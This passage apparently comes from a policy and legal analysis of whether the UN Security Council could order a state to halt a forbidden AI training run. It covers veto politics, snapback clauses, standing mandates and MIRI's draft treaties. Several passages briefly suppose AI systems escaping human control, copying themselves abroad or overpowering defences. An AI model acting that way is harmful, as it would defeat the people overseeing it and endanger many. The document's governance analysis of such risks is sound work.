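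A draft can also fail without a veto. In March 2026 a Russian draft on the war in Iran won only four votes, five short of the nine it needed. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) called the American vote against it a veto, but the draft would have failed without that vote. On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, and Russia's rival draft then failed with three votes in favour and eleven abstentions. Lederer reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026) that the two defeats ended a 35-year peacekeeping mission.

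These counts leave out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto seemed certain. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto. The term also covers drafts that sponsors weakened under threat of a veto, as Bahrain did. Hidden vetoes are hard to document because the Council usually publishes a draft only when its sponsors expect it to pass. *Living with the Veto* names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where veto threats prevented meaningful action. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorisation because its members feared a Russian and possibly a Chinese veto. According to the United Nations, Myanmar's delegate has complained that "de facto vetoes" paralyse the Council's work on his country.

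The Council can still authorise force when no permanent member objects strongly enough to veto it. In November 2025 it approved an international force for Gaza by 13 votes to none. Global Issues reported that Russia and China abstained, despite concern that Russia would use its veto.

### Six possible hosts

The table gives the expected outcome for the same 100,000 chips and forbidden training run in different host states. The Council has never voted on a case like this, so the outcomes are inferred from its members' votes on other subjects.

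| Host | Likely result for an order to stop and hand over the chips | Likely result for an authorisation of force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | American veto, so probably no draft | American veto, so probably no draft |
| China | Chinese veto, so probably no draft | Chinese veto, so probably no draft |
| Russia, France or the United Kingdom | Veto by the host | Veto by the host |
| A close partner of a permanent member | Veto, unless the partner has defied its protector | Veto |
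| An isolated state | Narrow adoption, with China and Russia abstaining | Uncertain, with a veto more likely than not |
| A state that has lost control of a system and asks for help | Adoption, perhaps unanimous | Adoption, if the force stays within the host's request |

A veto would most clearly block a mandate against a permanent member, because each could vote on measures against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully, not when it acts under Chapter VII. Britain and France have not cast a veto in almost 37 years, and both have promised not to vote against credible drafts meant to stop mass atrocities. But that promise doesn't cover training runs, and neither government is likely to let the Council confiscate computers on its soil. Their vetoes matter much less here than the American and Chinese ones,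 because Europe has so few chips.

If the target state is a close partner of a permanent member, a veto depends on whether that member wants the training run to continue. If the UAE were training a forbidden system with US approval, the United States would veto a mandate. If the United States opposed the training, it might support an order to stop, though it would probably try its own export controls first. A permanent member may also accept a mild measure against a partner and refuse a harsh one. Britain, France and the United States repeatedly shielded South Africa, but in 1977 they let the Council impose a binding arms embargo on it. They might similarly let the Council ban a partner from getting new chips but veto an air strike.

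A mandate looks most likely to pass against an isolated state, but the vote could be close. If China and Russia abstained, the sponsors would need the United States, Britain, France and six of the ten elected members. The Council renewed its sanctions on South Sudan in 2026 with the minimum nine votes in favour and six abstentions, including China's and Russia's, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Renews Sanctions on South Sudan for One Year* (2026). Some members complained that the Council was overlooking African views. Developing countries might be at least as reluctant to take civilian computers from another developing country.

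The use of force would be harder to approve. China and Russia abstained in March 2011 when the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and later complained that NATO had used the mandate to help overthrow Libya's government. That experience gives them a strong reason to veto an authorisation they might once have allowed.

Unpopular governments can still have powerful protectors, as Myanmar and North Korea show. A government without one would have trouble getting 100,000 advanced chips, though it could try to smuggle them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI compute. Even the low estimate exceeds State A's cluster, which would be equivalent to roughly 230,000 H100s. But those smugglers were supplying one of the world's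 largest economies, and a small, isolated country would find it harder to pay for that many chips or hide them.

The Council has often helped governments that asked for help. In June 2008 it unanimously authorised states to pursue pirates into Somali waters with the consent of Somalia's transitional government. In October 2023, at the request of Haiti's government, it authorised a Kenyan-led force to help Haiti's police fight gangs. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

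If a government lost control of an AI system and asked for help, its consent would make it lawful for foreign experts to enter its data centres without a mandate. A mandate would matter if copies of the system were running in other countries, because the Council could order every state to find them and shut them down. Even the United States or China might ask for such an order if one of its own systems escaped, but either could veto a version that let foreign inspectors search its data centres for copies. Governments may also delay asking for help, because they would have to admit the accident and might then have to accept inspectors.

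### The most capable systems are in states with a veto

The Council is therefore most likely to act against states that are not building the most capable AI. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The data covers only a selection of notable models, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion. If more capable systems are more dangerous, the Council could not authorise action against the system most likely to cause a catastrophe, because either state could veto it.

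A mandate might even make matters worse by letting the United States and China hold back competitors while continuing to train larger systems themselves. Other governments would expect this and have less reason to accept a limit, because only they would face Council action for breaking it. The mandate depends on State A having accepted a limit, so their reluctance would weaken the case for the finding as well as the vote.

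Supporters of a mandate might reply that the Council's permanent members can also veto action against their own nuclear weapons. These members are the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and their veto power did not stop the Council from disarming Iraq. But the comparison is only partly reassuring. Nuclear states have kept control of their weapons for decades, and have threatened retaliation to deter each other from using them. An AI developer might cause a catastrophe by accident, which the threat of retaliation does little to prevent.

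On the current distribution of chips, the objection is correct. The two best replies are both about how the distribution of danger might change.

### If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train systems above a certain size. Each would enforce the limit on its own companies under its own laws, which would make other countries more attractive to developers who wanted to exceed it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that getting a data centre running quickly matters more to its profits than cheap electricity or tax breaks. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its lifetime. A ban on large training runs at home would be a much greater obstacle than a delay, so some companies might move their training abroad.

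The two governments would then share an interest in stopping a third state from overtaking them. A similar interest in North Korea led the Council, for a time, to adopt a series of unanimous resolutions imposing sanctions on the country's weapons programmes, from 2006 to 2017.

Such an agreement would not guarantee a mandate, because Russia has its own veto and often uses it when China abstains. In April 2024, Russia blocked a draft resolution on weapons of mass destruction in outer space while China abstained, a month after it had ended the panel on North Korea. Russia has few AI chips, so it might lose little from a limit on training, but it could still want to protect a partner or ask for something in return for its vote.

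Cooperation between the United States and China could also break down. In May 2022 China joined Russia in vetoing new measures against North Korea, after years of voting for sanctions. A mandate that depended on American and Chinese cooperation could lose support after two years, when the draft clauses would require renewal.

The United States might not need the Council for many of the third states either. It could order American companies to stop their training runs in Abu Dhabi or anywhere else. The mandate would matter most for chips owned by another government or its companies, or supplied by smugglers.

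This reply is therefore good only if the United States and China reach an agreement. So far they have agreed to talk and to tell each other about AI incidents, and the United States has rejected global governance of AI. Even with an agreement, the Council could do nothing if either country broke it. Each would have to rely on its own means of detecting and punishing the other's violations.

### If dangerous training needed less compute

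Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train an AI system of a given ability. If this trend continues, more states without a veto will be able to train systems that only American and Chinese companies can train today.

It matters a great deal how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls to a third of its previous level each year. If training a system with that ability takes 10^27 FLOP now, it would take 10^25 in a little over four years. State A would need all 100,000 of its chips for nearly four months to train the system today, but by then it would need only 1,000 chips for the same length of time.

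Cheaper training would also help American and Chinese companies, which could use the same algorithms on far more chips and would probably still have the most capable systems. Whether cheaper training weakens the reply depends on what makes a system dangerous. If the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, State A becomes a threat once it can train a system with that ability, even if American systems are far ahead. If only the most advanced systems could escape human control or overpower other countries' defences, the cases that matter would still be in the United States and China.

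Falling compute requirements would also make a mandate harder to carry out. A thousand Blackwell chips need only about two megawatts of power, and the classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite could not detect a site that small. By the time many governments could train a dangerous system, some could do so at sites that outsiders would struggle to find, and the Council could not name an unknown site in a mandate. The mandate would be most useful while State A can afford the training but still needs a large, visible data centre for it, a period that would last only a few years on the illustrative figures.

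State A might also obtain a capable model without training one, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). State A could download such a model and train it further with a modest number of chips. The Council might order State A to stop, but if the original developer were American or Chinese, a veto could prevent the Council from ordering the developer to stop publishing new models.

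## Can the veto be avoided or designed around?

Governments have been trying to avoid the veto since 1946, and most of their ideas could be applied to AI. States have a few limited options under the Charter. The permanent members could also give up the veto for one kind of case before they know who the violator will be, or states could write a treaty that does not depend on the Council.

### The duty to abstain

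Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council acts under Chapter VI, which deals with settling disputes peacefully. The duty could still help at an early stage, because the Council can investigate a dispute under Chapter VI and recommend a solution. If other governments accused China of breaking a training limit, China would in principle have to abstain from the vote on an investigation, but it could ignore a recommendation to admit inspectors. The duty covers only the parties to the dispute, so a permanent member that was merely protecting State A could still use its veto.

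Council members have rarely applied the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from certain votes since the 1950s. When Russia vetoed the draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway objected that Russia should have abstained, but Russia's vote counted.

A permanent member cannot veto a procedural decision, such as whether to hold a meeting. In June 2026 China and Russia voted against holding a meeting on the Iran sanctions and lost by 11 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Nine members could therefore force a public debate on a training run in the United States or China, though they could not stop the run itself.

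### Going to the General Assembly

In August 1950 the Soviet Union ended a boycott of the Council and began vetoing measures on the war in Korea. The General Assembly responded that November with the Uniting for Peace resolution. Under it, the Assembly can take up a matter and recommend collective measures if a veto stops the Council from acting on aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to the peace. Nine Council members can call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice, and no permanent member can veto their request. The Assembly's recommendation needs a two-thirds majority of those voting.

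The wording of Uniting for Peace does not help in State A's case. It allows the General Assembly to recommend armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but State A's training run is at most a threat to the peace.

The Assembly could recommend an embargo instead. In May 1951, when Chinese troops were fighting in Korea, it recommended that states stop supplying China with arms, oil and other strategic goods. Western governments largely complied, but the Soviet Union did not.

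The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1962 that only the Council can require coercive action. If the Assembly recommended that the chip designer's home state withhold licences, that state would have political support, but it could not rely on Article 103 if State A accused it of breaking a trade agreement. A minority of lawyers think the Assembly can make an otherwise illegal use of force lawful by recommending it.

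The Assembly may be more useful for collecting evidence. In December 2016, after several Russian vetoes on Syria, it set up a body to gather evidence of crimes there for future trials. The investigators did not need Syria's consent because they worked from outside the country. A similar body could collect satellite images, shipping records and whistleblowers' testimony about State A's chips.

The Assembly might also continue an inspection mission that State A had accepted if a permanent member vetoed its renewal. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* finds precedents for the Assembly to respond when a veto ends a UN peace operation, as happened in Western Sahara in October 2026. State A would still have to let the inspectors stay.

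### Pledges, debates and Charter amendment

More than 100 states, including Britain and France, have signed a 2015 code of conduct in which they promise not to vote against credible Security Council resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. China, Russia and the United States have not signed it.

Governments could write a similar code for AI catastrophes, but it would be harder to apply. Observers can often see that an atrocity is under way, whereas a permanent member could deny that a training run was dangerous and claim its pledge did not apply. When France first proposed limiting the veto in 2013, it wanted an exception for cases involving a permanent member's vital national interests. The United States and China would probably both claim such an exception for their leading AI companies.

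In April 2022 the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, which requires its president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto. Global Issues reported that the Assembly debated the vetoes of 17 September 2026 on the Iran panel on 1 October, the tenth working day. State A's cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in those two weeks, twelve times the limit assumed in the draft mandate. The debate need not end in a resolution, and it cannot overturn the veto. But the permanent member has to defend its vote in front of every other government, which might matter if it wanted those governments' support for its own AI rules.

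Abolishing the veto would require amending the Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of UN members must adopt and ratify an amendment, and all five permanent members must be among those that ratify it.

The need for every permanent member to ratify a Charter amendment does not always block reform. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the change by 1965. The enlargement did not affect their vetoes, though. Many current reform proposals would add permanent members, and giving the new members vetoes would make a mandate even harder to pass.

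### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States tried to remove the veto for a single technology, atomic energy. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

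The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic bombs before agreeing on inspections, rather than after. It also refused any change to the veto. America's allies had a majority in the UN, and the Soviet government expected them to outvote it in both the Council and the new authority. It objected to foreigners inspecting and managing parts of its economy, and it was secretly developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

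In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the commission's proposals.

China would object for similar reasons if the United States proposed today to remove the veto over AI violations. The United States has more than 70% of the world's AI compute and might keep its lead while governments set up the inspections. Many of the other governments voting on violations would be American allies.

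The permanent members could have adopted Baruch's idea without amending the Charter, by promising in a treaty not to use their vetoes in atomic cases. But a veto cast in breach of that treaty would probably still have defeated a resolution, because the Charter's voting rule would not have changed.

Some American officials doubted that the provision would have mattered. Dean Acheson, the senior State Department official who oversaw the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought that a punishment clause would antagonise the Soviet Union without making anyone safer. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to risk war with it, whatever the voting rule. Likewise, if nobody had a veto, the Council could order the United States or China to hand over its AI chips, but someone would still have to enforce the order.

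### The snapback in resolution 2231

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement kept the veto but reversed its effect. The Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement on Iran's*, 2015). It then lifted its earlier sanctions but created a snapback procedure to restore them.

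Any state taking part in the agreement could tell the Council that it believed another participant was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. The sanctions would return after the 30 days unless the Council adopted the draft, so a permanent member could bring them back by vetoing it but could not use its veto to keep them lifted. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

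The United States was the first to try to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020, although it had left the nuclear agreement two years earlier. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that resolution 2231 named it as a participant and gave it a fixed right to start the process. Nearly all the other Council members disagreed, and the Council president declined to act on the request.

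Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025. The facts were fairly clear by then, since Iran's stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the limit in the agreement, according to an IAEA finding quoted in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. The Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored from 27 September.

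Russia and China joined Iran in calling the European notification "null and void". In a letter published by the United Nations (2025), Russia argued that a participant first had to take its complaint through the agreement's own dispute procedure, and that the Europeans could not invoke the agreement because they had broken it themselves. Britain, France and Germany replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020, and Britain told the Council that resolution 2231 required only a notification. The resolution's text supports Britain, because it makes the 30 days run from the notification and mentions no earlier step. Russia's second argument is more serious, but it depends on whether the Europeans had broken the agreement.

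No court has settled whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force. Britain and France maintain that they are, while Russia and China say that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue (the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, an automatic transcript of a meeting in 2026).

Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct the bodies meant to monitor them. The Secretary-General proposed experts for a panel, but Council members never approved them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel's mandate then expired because of the vetoes of 17 September 2026. At the June 2026 meeting, Colombia regretted that the sanctions committee could not operate regularly, and the United Nations reports that the United States accused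 two members of blocking the committee's report.

A snapback clause for AI would therefore need to protect the inspectors from a later veto. The Council could appoint them for the whole mandate and let the Secretary-General replace them. It could also make the inspectors' report, rather than a rival's complaint, the trigger for the snapback, and state expressly that no other step was required first. The 30-day period would have to be much shorter, because State A's cluster could perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

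Snapback would work best for measures that need only one willing government. An embargo on Iran is weak if China and Russia ignore it. But if State A's chips needed regular licences from a single American company, the US government could have those licences withheld even if every other permanent member called the snapback invalid.

Snapback also cannot help with a first offence, because it only restores earlier Council measures. In Iran's case, it restored six resolutions that the Council passed on the country's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, and any permanent member could have vetoed each of them at the time. State A has never been under Council measures, so there would be nothing to restore.

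### A standing mandate

The Council could avoid that problem by adopting the measures before any state had broken the limit. In the 2000s, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, proposed something similar for nuclear inspections. He suggested that the Council pass a general resolution under which any state that the IAEA found in breach of its safeguards agreement would automatically face tougher inspections. The Council has not adopted his proposal.

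For AI, an invented clause could read:

> If the inspectors report that any state is carrying out a training run above 10^25 FLOP, all states shall stop supplying chips, updates, licences and cloud services to that state after 72 hours, unless the Council decides otherwise.

The last phrase works like the snapback. The target's protector would need nine votes and no veto to stop the embargo, so one permanent member could keep it in place with its veto.

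The Council has already made general rules for all states under Chapter VII, as in resolution 1540. A standing mandate would go further because inspectors would decide when the measures applied to a particular state. State A could object that only the Council can make a finding under Article 39. The Council could weaken that objection by finding in advance that any training run above the limit is a threat to the peace. Inspectors would then decide only whether such a run was taking place. But the finding would apply to AI in general, so it would attract the same opposition as the climate draft.

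An automatic embargo is also more plausible than an automatic authorisation of force. In 2002 and 2003, China, France and Russia insisted that resolution 1441 did not automatically permit an attack on Iraq. They would be even less likely to authorise force in advance against a state not yet identified.

The permanent members might accept a standing mandate if they could not predict which state it would be used against. But the United States and China carry out most of the largest training runs, so each would expect the mandate to apply to itself and could veto it. Both might agree to a mandate that exempted the permanent members, but other governments would resent the exemption, and it would leave the most capable systems outside the mandate.

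Even with that exemption, a standing mandate would make permanent members decide how to vote before they knew whether the violator was a close partner. This would be most useful in a place like the UAE, where a vote held after a violation might depend on which permanent member's companies were using the chips.

### Two draft treaties

States could also agree by treaty to let one another disable AI compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has produced two draft treaties that deal with the veto very differently. One, by Scher and colleagues, is an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two of the institute's leaders. Both would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

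| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the governing council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states |
| Most decisions | Consensus | Majority vote |
| Inspection of a suspected site at short notice | Needs both countries' approval | Needs a majority |
| Emergency change to a training limit | Lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it | Lapses after 30 days unless a majority approves it |

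The fifteen-member council resembles the Security Council without the veto. Eight members could approve an inspection in the United States over its objection and, if they then found a violation, require the country to give up chips. The Baruch Plan tried to achieve the same kind of enforcement without a veto. The United States and China would have little reason to join, because they could be outvoted on their own AI industries.

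The US–China draft is easier for both countries to accept because each keeps a veto, but this means China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues try to compensate by having each country's intelligence agencies check on the other, and by giving both countries all the information the treaty's technical body collects. These measures might reveal a violation, but the governing council could not order the violator to stop without the violator's own vote.

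Both drafts allow any party to take "Protective Actions" without a prior vote if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence in violation of the rules. These actions can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but the governing council reviews them only afterwards. In the US–China draft, either country could block a finding that its own attack had been unjustified.

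Both drafts include an appeal to the UN Security Council, along with sanctions and visa bans, among the steps that would normally come before Protective Actions. A state only has to appeal, so it could go ahead even if a permanent member vetoed the mandate. The drafts also let a state skip these steps in an emergency. State A's cluster would pass the drafts' limit within hours, so a state could easily claim it had no time to appeal.

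### Self-defence and consent

Both drafts base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51, in almost identical wording. The parties would recognise that the development of superintelligence anywhere threatens all of them, and that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". However, Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. A group of states cannot change the Charter's meaning for everyone else, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft on If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

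Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and Operation Desert Fox as precedents, but these do not solve this problem. They show that states attack weapons programmes, but not that the attacks were lawful.

Consent is a better legal basis between states that have joined the treaty. A state can agree in advance to let another do something on its territory that would otherwise be illegal. This would work well for a remote lock. If State A had agreed by treaty that its chips would stop working unless inspectors renewed the chips' licences, the inspectors could let the licences lapse without a Council mandate. The lock would be lawful, though State A might still withdraw its consent or try to remove the lock.

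Advance consent to an attack is much more doubtful. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, and lawyers still argue over whether the treaty could permit force. The members of the African Union have given it a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union threatened to send 5,000 troops to Burundi without the government's agreement, but its leaders backed down the following month.

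Some lawyers think a clear promise in a treaty is enough to establish consent to later force. Others argue that consent must exist when the attack takes place, because a state cannot sign away the protection of a rule as fundamental as the ban on using force. On the second view, State A could make an air strike illegal by objecting to it. The draft treaties include a clause meant to prevent this, in which the parties agree that a proper Protective Action is not an act of aggression. That might discourage other parties from retaliating, but it would not settle for a court whether the strike was legal.

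A party could also leave. MIRI's *Summary* says that a state withdrawing from the US–China draft must give 12 months' notice and cooperate with steps to ensure it cannot pursue superintelligence afterwards. In the other draft, a departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. These terms are much stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice and lets a state keep its equipment. A government could still expel the inspectors and keep its chips, but it would then be breaking the treaty rather than merely leaving it.

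A state that never joined would have no such obligations, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. The parties could lawfully refuse to sell chips to an outsider, subject to their trade agreements. Both drafts extend Protective Actions to outsiders, but the parties could not give one another permission to bomb a state outside the treaty.

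Allowing attacks on non-party states without a Council mandate could endanger the whole treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and courts cannot save it by removing the offending clause. The ban on aggression is such a norm. The drafters could argue that Protective Actions are self-defence and therefore not aggression, but it would be safer to require a Council mandate for attacks on non-parties. That would bring back the veto in the cases where the treaty most needed enforcement.

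### Acting after a blocked vote

If every lawful route failed, a government that feared a catastrophe might attack anyway. NATO did this over Kosovo, a province of Yugoslavia whose mainly Albanian population was under attack by government forces. In 1998 the Council had found that the situation threatened peace in the region and had made demands of Yugoslavia under Chapter VII, but it had not authorised force. NATO's members expected a veto, so they did not ask for a vote and bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, starting on 24 March 1999.

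Two days after the bombing began, Russia asked the Council to condemn it, but only China and Namibia joined Russia in voting for the draft, and twelve members voted against it. That June, after Yugoslavia had agreed to withdraw its forces, the Council authorised an international military presence in Kosovo by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. These votes do not show that the Council considered the bombing lawful, although supporters of the bombing sometimes read them as approval after the event. Members can refuse to condemn an act for political reasons without thinking it lawful, and the Council did not declare the bombing legal in the June resolution.

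An independent commission set up on Sweden's initiative and chaired by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham concluded in 2000 that NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It considered the campaign illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. Many governments rejected such reasoning. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, said that the "so-called right of humanitarian intervention" had no basis in the Charter.

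The commission's reasoning would be difficult to apply to State A. It wanted future interventions to respond to severe and continuing abuses, or to great civilian suffering in a collapsed state, and to aim mainly at protecting victims directly. A dangerous training run has no victims yet, so the attackers would be relying on a prediction, as Israel did at Osirak. Even if they were right, a successful attack would prevent the catastrophe, and they might never be able to prove that it would have happened. Their case would be much closer to Kosovo if State A's system were already causing deaths and the government could not or would not shut it down.

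A government that had already decided to bomb State A's data centre might prefer not to ask for a mandate first, because a vote with little support could weaken its case. If twelve members voted in favour and one permanent member vetoed the draft, the government could say that most of the Council agreed with it. But if only six voted in favour, as might happen if the draft relied on a disputed prediction about AI, the vote would be evidence against it. The failure to find a majority for a second resolution on Iraq in 2003 weakened the American and British case for the invasion that followed.
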